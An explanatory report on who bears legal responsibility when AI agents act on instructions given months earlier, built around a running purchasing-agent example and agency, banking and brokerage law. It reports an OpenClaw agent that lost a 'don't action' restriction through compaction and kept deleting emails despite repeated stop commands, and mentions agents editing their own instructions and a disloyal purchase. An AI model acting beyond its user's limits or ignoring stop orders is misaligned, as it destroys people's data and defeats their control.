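# Who answers when an AI agent acts on instructions given long before

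## How AI agents come to act on old instructions

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and take actions, such as buying goods or sending messages, towards a goal someone has given it. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the usual design, in which a large language model does the planning and uses tools, which are pieces of ordinary program code, to query a database, place an order or run a command. An agent therefore differs from a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to act on.

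People can give an AI agent a standing instruction, which it carries out later, repeatedly, or when some condition is met, without being told again. The interval between the instruction and the act can last a few hours or several years. Meanwhile, prices change, products are discontinued, people change jobs and companies update their software. If the act then causes a loss, the person who gave the instruction, the business that deployed the agent or the company that made it may have to bear it. Most of the law for deciding who is responsible developed around human agents, employees and ordinary products.

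### Four forms of delayed instruction

A scheduled task runs at times the user sets in advance. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user saves a prompt (a written instruction) and chooses the model, code repositories and connected services. The task then runs hourly, nightly, weekly or once on a future date. It runs on Anthropic's servers, even when the user's laptop is shut. ChatGPT has a similar feature, and OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* shows a recurring birthday reminder set to "Never end". Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) advertises an agent that works in the background while the phone is locked. Its help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline.

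Under Anthropic's design, an agent starting a scheduled run treats the saved prompt as its assignment, but the trigger proves only that an authorised session on the account stored the text earlier. The prompt "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run". Courts don't have to follow this design rule, but it is an unusually direct acknowledgement that an instruction given in the past differs from consent given now. By default, however, a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval, and only some cases still stop for a human answer.

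An instruction with a conditional trigger, such as "buy when stock falls below 200", has no date. The agent watches for the event and acts when it happens. Amazon lets US customers tell its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to buy a T-shirt when it costs $15 or less. The assistant checks the price regularly and completes the purchase with the customer's default payment method. Such a request lasts six months by default, according to a user's guide on the bargain forum Slickdeals. For businesses, Peak's *Agentic Inventory Management* offers a "Reorder Agent" that negotiates with suppliers and places purchase orders when stock falls below set limits. A person steps in when an order falls outside those limits.

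Products with nearly the same trigger can differ in how recently a person made the last decision. Google also sells a checkout agent that reacts to a target price, but it notifies the user, who reviews the purchase before the agent buys. Amazon offers both arrangements. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that its Auto-Buy feature completes the purchase, while its Scheduled Actions can fill a cart and leave the customer to check out. When an order goes through, the last human decision may be months old with Auto-Buy but only a minute old if the customer reviews the purchase first.

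An open-ended goal specifies the result and lets the agent decide how to reach it. On 30 April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about a new feature of this kind in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent keeps looping until it evaluates the goal as complete or uses up a set budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises users to name one objective and one stopping condition, and says they need not monitor the run, which can last many hours. That is short compared with a reorder instruction that stays in place all year, but a single sentence from the user can still lead to a great many actions, none of which the user saw beforehand.

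An agent given a goal without a stopping condition tends to keep acting on it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave twenty researchers two weeks in February 2026 to probe agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines. The seemingly simple instruction to check email and respond when appropriate led to repeated replies to the same messages because nobody had specified when to stop, and getting the wording right took several days.

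A standing configuration is a text that the agent's software loads at the start of every session. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* explains how to grant an agent "permanent operating authority" by writing into a file what it may do, what triggers it to act, which actions need sign-off and when it must stop and ask. One sample entry requires the owner to review every social media post for the first 30 days and then moves to "standing approval", so the agent's authority widens simply because time has passed. Agents can also keep notes from earlier conversations in memory files. Shapira and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent can modify all of these files, including its own operating instructions. An agent acting in September may therefore be following a text that differs from the one the user wrote in January.

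Users combine these forms. In OpenClaw, a standing order defines the work and a scheduled job starts it. Some delayed actions have no instruction behind them. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes "inferred commitments", an optional feature that picks up follow-ups from ordinary conversation and delivers them later. OpenAI tells users that connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a weekly finance update they didn't request.

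Before most of these products existed, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law at Harvard, described what the forms have in common as a "set-it-and-forget-it" quality in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He compares it to two theories of motion. In Aristotle's physics a thing moves only while something pushes it, whereas in Newton's it keeps moving until something stops it. A subscription is Aristotelian because the customer has to keep paying, and the payments give the customer a chance to reconsider and leave a trail back to the payer. Buying ten years of computing in advance and setting an agent running on it removes both. The agent carries on, and "whoever got it started might be long gone". Zittrain proposed limiting the number of steps an agent may take before a person revives it.

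The commercial services of 2026 do not let agents keep running as freely as Zittrain describes. Anthropic pauses scheduled tasks when a subscription pauses, and the user has to turn them back on afterwards. OpenAI may pause tasks that have gone inactive. These checks depend on payment and activity, and do not test whether the instruction still makes sense. An OpenClaw agent on its owner's own machine is closer to what Zittrain describes.

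### What changes during the interval

Zittrain observes that simple "if this, then that" rules are written as if no one else will change what they do. His example is a $20 used book that Michael Eisen found on Amazon at about $2.4 million. Eisen worked out that one seller's rule set a price just under the competitor's, while the competitor's rule added roughly 30 percent to the first seller's price. Each rule made commercial sense, but together they kept raising the price. A standing purchase order usually meets more ordinary changes, such as a price rise, a better product or a safety recall. Its trigger measures only one thing, the stock count or the price, so it doesn't respond to changes in anything the user did not think to measure.

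Users' wants and circumstances also change. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, shoppers may discover far too late that they no longer want the garden tools they asked the bot to watch months earlier. Pan, in *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit*, imagines an employee who asks for a weekly reminder to check a software integration. Six months later, the employee has moved to another team and the company has dropped the integration, but the task still runs and still costs money. Pan doubts that asking users for an end date when they set up a task would help much, because people who want something done weekly are optimistic about its future and will answer "just leave it running".

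A user's legal position can change too. The user may sell the business, become insolvent, lose mental capacity or die, and none of this affects a trigger based on a stock count. The other party to a transaction may not notice the change either. Anthropic ties each scheduled task to an individual account, and anything the task does through linked services appears as that person's own act.

The vendor may replace the model behind the agent. An instruction in ordinary language leaves a lot to interpretation, such as whether a different bottle size will do or whether a warning on the product page is a reason to stop. Two models can handle the same instruction differently, so a user who tested one in January knows little about how the other will act. Anthropic reduces this risk by having the user select the model for every run. Changes to the surrounding software can also affect what an agent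 does. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, scheduled jobs frequently failed to run until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February fixed the errors. An owner who had given up on such a job could find it running again after a routine update.

An agent's tools and credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other services) may stop working, or they may keep working after they are no longer needed. If a Claude Code task loses its connection to GitHub, the site where it fetches code, it skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off. Pan describes a task that instead keeps calling a service with an invalid key and logs errors that nobody reads. Access that outlasts its purpose is more dangerous because the agent can still do things that nobody now wants. By default, Anthropic includes all of a user's connected services in a new task and leaves the user to remove the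 unnecessary ones. OpenClaw narrowed the problem in version 2.0, released in October 2026. According to notes by the blogger dsebastien, an automation's connected tools now keep only the authority they had when someone created or reauthorised the automation, and the software checks that authority against current policy on every run.

### A restriction that dropped out of memory

The agent's own record of its restrictions can also change. A language model works from a limited amount of text at a time, called its context. When a session grows too long for the context, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Anything the shorter version omits no longer guides the agent unless the software supplies it again from a file.

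Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported a case of this in February 2026. In messages that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue describes asking an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, and telling it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by Yue's account the agent "lost my original instruction" and began deleting emails. Screenshots show Yue telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. Yue could not stop it from the phone and had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

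The extent of the damage is uncertain. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it reportedly tried to delete them. The explanation of the cause comes from Yue, who was not sure of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later message in which Yue said she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* gives most prominence to Yue calling it a "rookie mistake".

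Compaction is still a plausible cause, because the same weakness appears elsewhere. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a reported fault in which long-running Codex goals lose their guiding prompt after compaction and continue without guardrails. OpenClaw's documentation advises users to put everything in the file rather than assume that an agent will remember spoken or chatted instructions. Shapira and colleagues describe a partial safeguard in OpenClaw, an automatic step that prompts the agent to save important information before compaction. In Yue's case, the volume of text triggered the loss, so no long wait was needed. An agent that works through months of messages in one continuing session will reach the limit on text many times.

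### Roles, and three meanings of "responsible"

Disputes over such acts involve four roles. The user is the person or business that gives the agent the instruction. The deployer is the business that uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to customers, and it may also be the user. The developer makes the AI model or the agent product; EU law calls it the provider or the manufacturer. A third party is anyone else who deals with the agent or is harmed by it.

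IMDA's working group of more than twenty members of Singapore's legal community identified seven roles. It separated companies that make models from companies that build agents with them, and listed suppliers of tools and of building platforms separately. The longer list helps when several companies blame one another. It also shows, as IMDA stresses, that model developers shape an agent's basic behaviour but know little about how people will use it, while those further down the chain know how it will be used but have less chance to change its behaviour. A long interval makes this harder, because the shop may change hands or the vendor may change its model supplier before anything goes wrong.

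Calling someone "responsible" for an agent's act can mean several things that lawyers keep apart. Attribution concerns whose act it is in law. If the agent's order counts as the shop's order, the shop has bought the goods. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a loss or bear a penalty. Blame is a judgement that someone failed to act as they should have, and it leads to liability mainly through the law of negligence. A shop can owe the price of goods it no longer wanted although nobody behaved badly, and a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product without proof of fault. A careless vendor may owe nothing if the carelessness harmed no one. The agent itself cannot answer for anything because, as IMDA notes, it is neither a human nor a legal person.

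IMDA identifies two obstacles to deciding who is responsible. Even when all the facts are known, it may be unclear who is to blame or how to divide the blame. Often the facts are never established, because finding them costs too much, takes too long or is hindered by trade secrets. A long gap between instruction and action worsens the second obstacle most, since models, files and settings may all have changed before anyone investigates.

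### The running example

One set of invented facts puts most of these changes into a single case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | A shop owner tells a purchasing agent to reorder a cleaning fluid whenever stock falls below 200 bottles, spending up to $5,000 an order. |
| March | The vendor that supplies the agent replaces the AI model inside it. |
| June | The manufacturer recalls the fluid. |
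| 15 September | Stock has fallen below 200. The agent orders 400 bottles at $12 each, $4,800 in all, and the shop sells them on. |
| October | The fluid injures a customer. |
| The next April | The customer's claim arrives. |

The instruction is a conditional trigger, and the interval is a little over eight months. The order was within both of the owner's limits, since stock was below 200 and the price was $200 under the ceiling. The instruction has no end date and no exception for recalled goods.

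The shop owner is the user and, because the agent works in the shop's own operations, also the deployer. The vendor is a developer, as is the company that makes the model if that is a different company. The supplier that filled the order and the injured customer are third parties outside the chain. The supplier wants the sale to stand so it can keep its $4,800, and the customer wants compensation from someone able to pay. By the time the customer's claim arrives, the instruction is about fifteen months old, and the model that was running when the owner gave it has been out of the product for more than a year.

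## Whether an old instruction still authorises the act

The supplier in the running example wants $4,800 for an order that nobody at the shop looked at. If a human purchasing manager had placed it, the claim would depend mainly on the manager's authority, meaning the power to bind the shop to a contract. American lawyers usually start with the American Law Institute's summary of the judge-made law of agency, and *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives its rules section by section. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, so its Restatement is not a statute, but courts often follow it.

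Section 1.01 describes agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software may well fall outside this definition because it may not count as a person. The rules are still worth applying as if the purchasing agent were human, because they cover old instructions in some detail.

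### Authority on the day of the act

Actual authority depends on what the principal has communicated to the agent, in words or by conduct. Under section 2.01, the agent must reasonably believe, "at the time of taking action", that the principal wants the agent to act in this way. For the cleaning fluid, that time is 15 September. The owner's instruction of 10 January is strong evidence of what the owner wanted on 15 September, but a court would still ask whether the agent could reasonably rely on it that day.

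Under Section 2.02, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent has authority to do what the principal specified or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows that the principal gives a phrase a particular meaning, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the words mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean in context, which includes "circumstances of which the agent has notice".

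Desai and Riedl (2026) illustrate the test in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* with an urgent delivery. At 3 p.m. a manager tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, since the manager stressed the urgency and set no price limit. Their shorter companion paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), varies the example by giving the assistant a $100 limit. An assistant who then spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

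The September order was within the owner's limit, so it passes that part of the test. But staying within the stated limits is not always enough. A manager who knew that the shop had stopped selling cleaning products could not rely on the January instruction, even if the order matched its wording exactly. If the owner privately stops wanting the product, however, the manager keeps the same authority until some sign of the change reaches them.

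The same test applies to forgotten restrictions. An assistant who forgets an order not to delete anything without permission, and then deletes a thousand emails, may sincerely believe the deletions are welcome, but that belief is not reasonable. If courts applied agency law to software by analogy, an agent that lost a restriction through compaction, as Summer Yue's apparently did, would also be acting without authority.

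### How actual authority ends

Section 3.06 lists the events that can end actual authority: the death of either party, the principal's loss of capacity, an agreement, a change of circumstances, revocation by the principal, renunciation by the agent, and anything else a statute specifies. The passage of time is not listed separately, and no fixed number of months ends an instruction, but a long silence can be one of the circumstances that should make an agent wonder whether the instruction still stands.

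**Revocation.** A principal can withdraw authority at any time, even after agreeing not to, although section 3.10 makes an exception for powers given as security, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's collateral. The withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it. If the owner had told the shop's staff in July to stop stocking the fluid but had not changed the purchasing agent's settings, that would not have revoked the agent's authority, because the message did not go to the agent. Yue told the agent itself to stop, and a human assistant would have lost all authority on reading that message.

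**Agreed expiry.** Authority ends when the parties have agreed it will. The owner's instruction has no end date. If it had been a purchase request to Amazon's shopping assistant, which expires after six months by default, it would have lapsed on 10 July, two months before the order.

Under section 3.07, an individual principal's death ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. If the owner ran the shop as a sole trader and died in August, a manager who had not heard would still have authority on 15 September, and the estate would have to honour the order. If the shop were a company that had begun winding up, the manager's authority would end at once unless some other law provided otherwise, and the section does not require notice. The outcome could therefore depend on paperwork the purchasing agent never sees.

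Loss of mental capacity affects authority much as death does. Section 3.04 requires the principal to have capacity when the agent acts, so it is not enough that the owner had capacity in January. Under section 3.08, however, the authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A written instrument can also preserve authority through incapacity, but few people who type a reorder rule into an app will have thought to write one.

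The notice rules protect a manager who acts in good faith on out-of-date information. They work tolerably well because other people tell the manager about events such as the owner's death. An AI agent that monitors only a stock count will not receive such news unless someone connects it to a source or types the news in. If a court applied the rules literally to such an agent, a dead owner's purchasing agent could keep its authority for years.

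Authority also ends when the agent dies or ceases to exist, so the effect of the vendor's replacing the model in March depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent was the model, its authority ended when it was replaced, and the new model began with none. It is more natural to treat the vendor's product as the agent, in which case the replacement did not end the authority, since the product kept the same account and saved instruction. The owner chose a service and may never have known which model ran it. Similarly, when a purchasing firm acts for a shop, its authority does not lapse each time an employee leaves.

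### Whether the June recall ended it

Under section 3.09, authority ends when something happens from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". Unlike the rules on death and revocation, the section does not mention notice. But what an agent should conclude depends on what the agent has reason to know, and section 2.02 limits the context of an instruction to circumstances of which the agent has notice. In agency law, notice generally covers facts a person has reason to know as well as facts the person actually knows. The recall by itself therefore does not end the agent's authority, because the agent did not know of it and could not have found out.

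If the recall notice reached the purchasing agent, perhaps in an email account it reads or as a banner on the supplier's product page, the agent's authority to buy the fluid very probably ended then, because few shop owners want 400 bottles they may have to send back. But some recalls cover only certain batches, and by September the manufacturer might have corrected the fault and resumed sales. A manager who knew that would have some reason to go ahead, though phoning the owner first would be better.

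The answer is less clear if the notice was on a public website that the agent could have searched but didn't. Section 8.08, as Desai and Riedl summarise it, requires agents to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally exercise, and to use any special skills they have. Much then depends on what buyers of cleaning chemicals normally do. A purchasing manager at a large chain probably checks for recalls, while a part-time assistant refilling shelves probably does not.

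The more sensible rule seems to be that the authority survives unless a competent buyer of that kind of product would have checked for changes. One could argue for holding an AI agent to the stricter standard, under which any discoverable fact that might have changed the owner's mind ends the authority, since a search takes the agent a few seconds and costs very little. But an agent with web access could have found out nearly everything that changed between January and September, so under that standard neither the owner nor the supplier could trust any order. For a chemical sold to the public, three months after a recall, it is unclear whether a competent buyer would have checked.

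An ordinary market change, such as a price rise, seldom shows that the principal would now object to a purchase, whereas a safety recall usually does. Riedl and Desai cite a real shopping agent that spent $31.43, including taxes and fees, on a dozen eggs. They note that an agent sent for groceries just after an outbreak of bird flu has to weigh a higher price against not getting a staple. People differ on whether they would pay the higher price.

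### Why the supplier may be paid anyway

Even if the recall ended the agent's actual authority, the shop may still owe the money because of apparent authority. Under section 2.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The owner may have created that belief by opening an account with the supplier for the agent to use, or by paying for earlier orders without complaint. Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority "does not by itself end" apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably hold the belief. A business that dismisses its buyer should therefore tell its suppliers as well as the buyer.

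The rule puts the risk of an out-of-date instruction on the person who gave it. Desai and Riedl explain that third parties could never rely on agents if principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones. A supplier cannot see the owner's January message or know that the owner has lost interest. Under section 2.05, a person who carelessly lets a third party believe in an agent's authority, or learns of the belief and takes no reasonable steps to correct it, may also be liable if the third party relied on it. An owner who notices invoices arriving from a forgotten purchasing agent and ignores them risks this liability.

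The supplier, though, trades in the product and may have received the manufacturer's recall notice before the shop did. If it knew of the recall, it would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the shop wanted 400 more bottles of the fluid. This helps the owner only if the purchasing agent's actual authority had already ended. If the agent had no notice of the recall and kept its actual authority, the supplier doesn't need to rely on apparent authority, and the owner would need a different objection, such as the condition of the goods.

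The shop also resold the bottles, which could amount to ratification (adopting an unauthorised act afterwards). Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts, so it would matter whether the owner had heard of the recall before the resale.

The UNIDROIT Principles, which parties can choose to govern cross-border contracts, have a similar rule (UNILEX, *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*). Under them, the end of an agent's authority does not affect a third party who neither knew nor ought to have known of it. The agent may also still do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal's interests. A purchasing agent that learned of the recall the day after ordering could therefore try to cancel the order, even though its authority to buy had ended.

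### Whether software can be an agent in law

The Restatement rejects the comparison made so far between the purchasing agent and a person. Its commentary, which Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Both roles require a person, meaning a human being, an organisation, a government body or some other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. Programs, like animals and inanimate objects, are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, takes the same position even where a program serves as an intermediary.

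Powell notices that the commentary describes programs this way "at present", and takes the phrase to mean that the description could change. In Powell's view, the drafters had simple automated programs in mind, whereas autonomous systems can deal with events that nobody planned for. Powell would have the law recognise such systems as persons, either directly or through a limited liability company that has no human members and follows the software's decisions. But the test is whether the law allows something to hold rights and owe duties, not whether it can cope with surprises. The law does not currently allow any program to hold rights or owe duties. Powell concedes that state legislatures could block the use of such companies by amending their statutes.

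Desai and Riedl warn that personhood could also let some defendants avoid liability by blaming their software. They cite Air Canada, which was sued over its chatbot's wrong answer about a discount and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

Others want to apply agency law to AI without granting it personhood. An article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM argues that treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents mainly protects the people who use and deal with them, and gives courts a large body of settled law to draw on. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues for starting with agency law and adjusting it case by case, because nobody can foresee every complication and design a complete framework from scratch. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue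 that the law can use agency principles to attribute an AI system's acts to people, and that this achieves the aim of the personhood proposals. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, accepts that current agency law lacks adequate tools for AI agents but would rebuild those tools rather than give them up.

The analogy is attractive for old instructions because it would let an owner argue that the September order lay outside the agent's authority, since the agent had read the recall notice. A supplier that also knew of the recall could not rely on apparent authority in response. Courts would need a substitute for the agent's "reasonable belief". They could ask what a reasonable person with the same information would have concluded, but they would then have to decide what information the software had. Apparent authority is easier to apply to software because it depends on the principal's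 conduct and the third party's belief, not on the agent's state of mind.

The analogy is much less useful to an owner who wants compensation. A human manager who acts without authority breaches section 8.09, and the shop can sue the manager for the loss, but a program has no money or anything else to lose. Kolt (2026) uses agency law and economics to identify problems with AI agents, including discretion, loyalty and the agent knowing more than its principal. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

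### Agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent

Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They would instead use the law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for engineering that meets it. Following the agency scholar Deborah DeMott, they describe a legal agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality, whereas they see a software agent as a tool that extends what the user can do. Software cannot consent to the relationship. It also doesn't fear being sued, and agency law relies on that fear to keep agents honest with principals and third parties.

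In some respects they think software is easier to control than people. A human agent has a duty to pass information to the principal but has, in their words, "great room to disobey", whereas a programmer can build reporting into the software. Much of their confidence rests on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. An AI agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 each can do so only if the shop's system accepts the order, and the shop decides what its system will accept. Unlike Kolt, they expect monitoring to be better with software than it ever was with people.

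Riedl and Desai also propose adding loyalty to the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers already train into models. Without it, an agent might buy an item for $450 from a seller that has a deal with the agent's company, even though another seller offers it for $425. A long interval between instruction and purchase makes this harder to detect, since the company and the seller could sign such a deal months after the user chose the product. Riedl and Desai also want agents to explain their actions beforehand, so that users can prevent mistakes, and afterwards, so that users can reverse them.

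Some of this would have helped the shop. A supplier could program its system to refuse orders for recalled products, or to request the date the owner last confirmed a standing instruction. If the owner had read an explanation sent before the September order, they might have looked the product up. Monitoring also depends on the owner's attention, and people give standing instructions largely so that they can stop watching.

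Engineers can also only prevent the harms on their list. Desai and Riedl reduce the legal idea of an agent to four points: acting within authority, acting reasonably where authority is implied, giving third parties the information they need, and the duties and liabilities that support all this. They leave out the rules on how authority ends. A developer who worked from their summary could build an agent that had firm spending limits and made full disclosure, but kept ordering recalled fluid indefinitely. Under their approach, developers could add sections 3.06 to 3.10 to the specification. But Desai and Riedl describe the approach as soft law, which creates expectations that a government cannot directly enforce, so a developer who left those sections out would not break any rule.

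### If the agent is only a tool

If courts keep to the Restatement's position, the supplier's case becomes simpler. The shop placed the order itself, using software, much as if it had filled in a web form. There is no agent whose authority could have ended, so neither the recall nor the change of model in March affects the question of authority. Statutes on automated contracting can also bind the user separately.

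When the agent is a tool, nobody has a duty under agency law to notice that circumstances have changed. A human purchasing manager must act within the authority that exists on the day, take reasonable care and tell the owner about important facts that come to light. Together, those duties would oblige the manager to consider in September whether the owner still wanted the fluid. The owner made the decision in January but has no such duty to revisit it, and the software cannot owe duties to anyone. People do miss recalls, so a human manager might have placed the same order, but the owner could then have sued the manager for carelessness.

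Treating the vendor as the agent would partly fill the gap. The vendor is a legal person, it can consent, and in many products it runs the software on its own servers. If it agreed to act as the shop's buyer, under the shop's control, it would owe the same duties as a human manager, including the duty to act on a recall notice. But vendors are unlikely to agree. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to follow those for existing software, which disclaim perfect operation. By contrast, when a bank carries out a customer's standing order, or a nurse follows a hospital's, the one acting on the old instruction is an institution or person that can owe duties.

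## What the law already does with standing orders

Banks, stockbrokers and hospitals all carry out instructions given long before, so their regulators have had to allow for circumstances that change in the meantime. They wrote their rules for people and institutions, with much narrower instructions in mind than the goals people now give AI agents.

### Regular payments from a bank account

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers who make electronic payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues it under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Section 1005.10 covers preauthorised transfers, which a consumer authorises in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals. For example, a gas company might collect its bill from a customer's account every month.

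*§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*, in the eCFR (the federal government's online edition of its regulations), requires the consumer to sign a written authorisation or approve it in an equivalent way. Whoever obtains the authorisation must give the consumer a copy. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, accepts digital signatures and security codes but requires terms that are "clear and readily understandable". A company cannot sign for a customer who has agreed only orally.

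The authorisation survives some changes during the interval. For example, an institution that takes over collecting the payments does not need a new authorisation. The vendor's replacement of the model in March is a little like this, but the new institution collects payments on the same terms, while a new model may interpret the same instruction differently.

If a payment will differ in amount from the last one or from the agreed sum, the company or the bank must send written notice at least 10 days beforehand. The consumer can choose to be notified only about payments outside a stated range, but the range must be one the consumer could have anticipated. For a gas bill, the CFPB suggests a range from the lowest summer bill to the highest winter bill.

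To stop a payment, the consumer tells the bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days before it is due. If the order is oral, the bank may ask for written confirmation within 14 days, and the order lapses if the confirmation doesn't arrive. A consumer can also withdraw the authorisation. Once the bank knows of the withdrawal, it must block that company's future debits and may not wait for the company to stop sending them. This matters because the company profits from an authorisation its customer has forgotten, and may be slow to act on a cancellation.

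Section 1005.10 sets no expiry date, so a monthly payment can continue for decades. By contrast, a bank need not pay a cheque more than six months old, although it may do so in good faith. This rule comes from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the US states have enacted with variations.

If a payment goes wrong, the bank usually has to investigate. *CFPB Issues Compliance Aid on Electronic Fund Transfers* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) explains that both unauthorised and incorrect transfers count as errors. A bank that ignores a valid stop-payment order is generally liable for the loss. If a company never obtained a proper authorisation, the company, not the bank, has broken the rule. The consumer normally has 60 days to report an error after the bank sends the first statement showing it. Someone who has stopped watching a standing instruction can easily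 miss that deadline.

The shop in the running example gets none of this protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Someone who gave an agent the same instruction for household cleaning supplies could rely on the protection.

### A customer who dies or loses capacity

Section 4-405 of the UCC protects a bank that pays after its customer has died. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-405* preserves the bank's authority until the bank knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act. Even then, for ten days after the death, the bank may pay cheques the customer wrote on or before the day they died, unless someone claiming an interest in the account orders it to stop. The New York State Senate's *Death or Incompetence of Customer* has nearly identical wording.

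When a customer loses mental capacity, the bank's authority ends only once the bank knows that a court has declared the customer incompetent. A worried phone call from a relative is not enough. This rule covers cheques and similar items, and Article 4A of the UCC has a comparable rule for payment orders such as wire transfers.

Suppose the shop owner, a sole trader, wrote the supplier a cheque and died in August. A bank that paid it in September without hearing of the death would have acted properly. Agency law gives a human purchasing manager much the same protection, but the bank is far more likely to learn of the death. Executors routinely write to banks, and banks have staff to deal with the letters. Most executors would not think to notify a purchasing agent.

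### Orders that wait in the stock market

A good-till-cancelled order is an order to buy or sell shares at a set price or better that stays open until someone fills or cancels it. A stop order is triggered when the share trades at or beyond the stop price. It then becomes a market order, which goes through at whatever price is available. The shop owner's instruction resembles both, since it combines a trigger with a spending limit.

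A customer who gives a broker a "good till cancelled" order can cancel it at any time before it goes through. Despite the name, brokers usually limit how long they keep such an order open, often to a few months, though the limit varies between firms.

Brokers also adjust open orders when a company pays a dividend. Suppose a share trades at $50, a customer has a standing order to buy at $48, and the company pays a $1 dividend. The share price tends to drop by about $1 on the first day that new buyers no longer receive the dividend, so the order might go through only because of that drop. The broker therefore lowers the limit to $47, unless the customer has marked the order "do not reduce".

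FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, now requires this adjustment under its Rule 5330, and the New York Stock Exchange once had its own rule for it. If nobody can work out the value of what the company is distributing, the broker must reconfirm the order with the customer before carrying it out. In a reverse split, which merges several shares into one, the broker must cancel open orders. So the broker adjusts an old order when arithmetic can preserve what the customer meant, and otherwise goes back to the customer or cancels. A product recall is more like the distribution that nobody can value, because no formula converts an order for 400 bottles into what the owner would now want.

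The NYSE stopped accepting stop orders and good-till-cancelled (GTC) orders in 2016. According to its *Elimination of Stop and GTC order types*, it cancelled all those still waiting after the close on 26 February. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2015) gives the NYSE's reasons. The exchange wanted simpler rules, and it argued that triggered stop orders could worsen volatility and sell shares in a falling market far below the quoted price.

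Shares fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015. Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders* reports that market orders on the NYSE rose sixfold in the first half hour while professional traders who normally stand ready to buy were withdrawing. FA Magazine's *NYSE Eliminates Stop, GTC Orders* quotes an exchange spokeswoman as saying that many small investors used stop orders as protection but "don't fully understand the risk profile". Their orders were carried out as instructed, but in conditions few of the investors had imagined when they placed them.

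The exchange's argument about good-till-cancelled (GTC) orders is more relevant to AI agents. According to the SEC notice, ending them would shift the responsibility for monitoring an order to the broker who entered it, "rather than leaving a GTC order at the Exchange until it gets executed". Brokers could still accept such orders from clients, but they had to hold and watch the orders themselves. A broker who departs from the customer's terms, or neglects the duty to seek the best available price, may have to compensate the customer. If the broker acts properly and the price is still bad, the customer bears the loss.

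Company insiders also use pre-arranged trading plans under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, and the main legal question is what the insider knew when adopting the plan.

### Standing orders in hospitals

A hospital standing order lets staff treat any patient who meets set criteria without asking a doctor first. A nurse might give a flu vaccine this way. Federal rules set four conditions on standing orders in hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people (42 CFR 482.24(c)(3)). Regulators added these conditions in a rule published in the Federal Register (2012).

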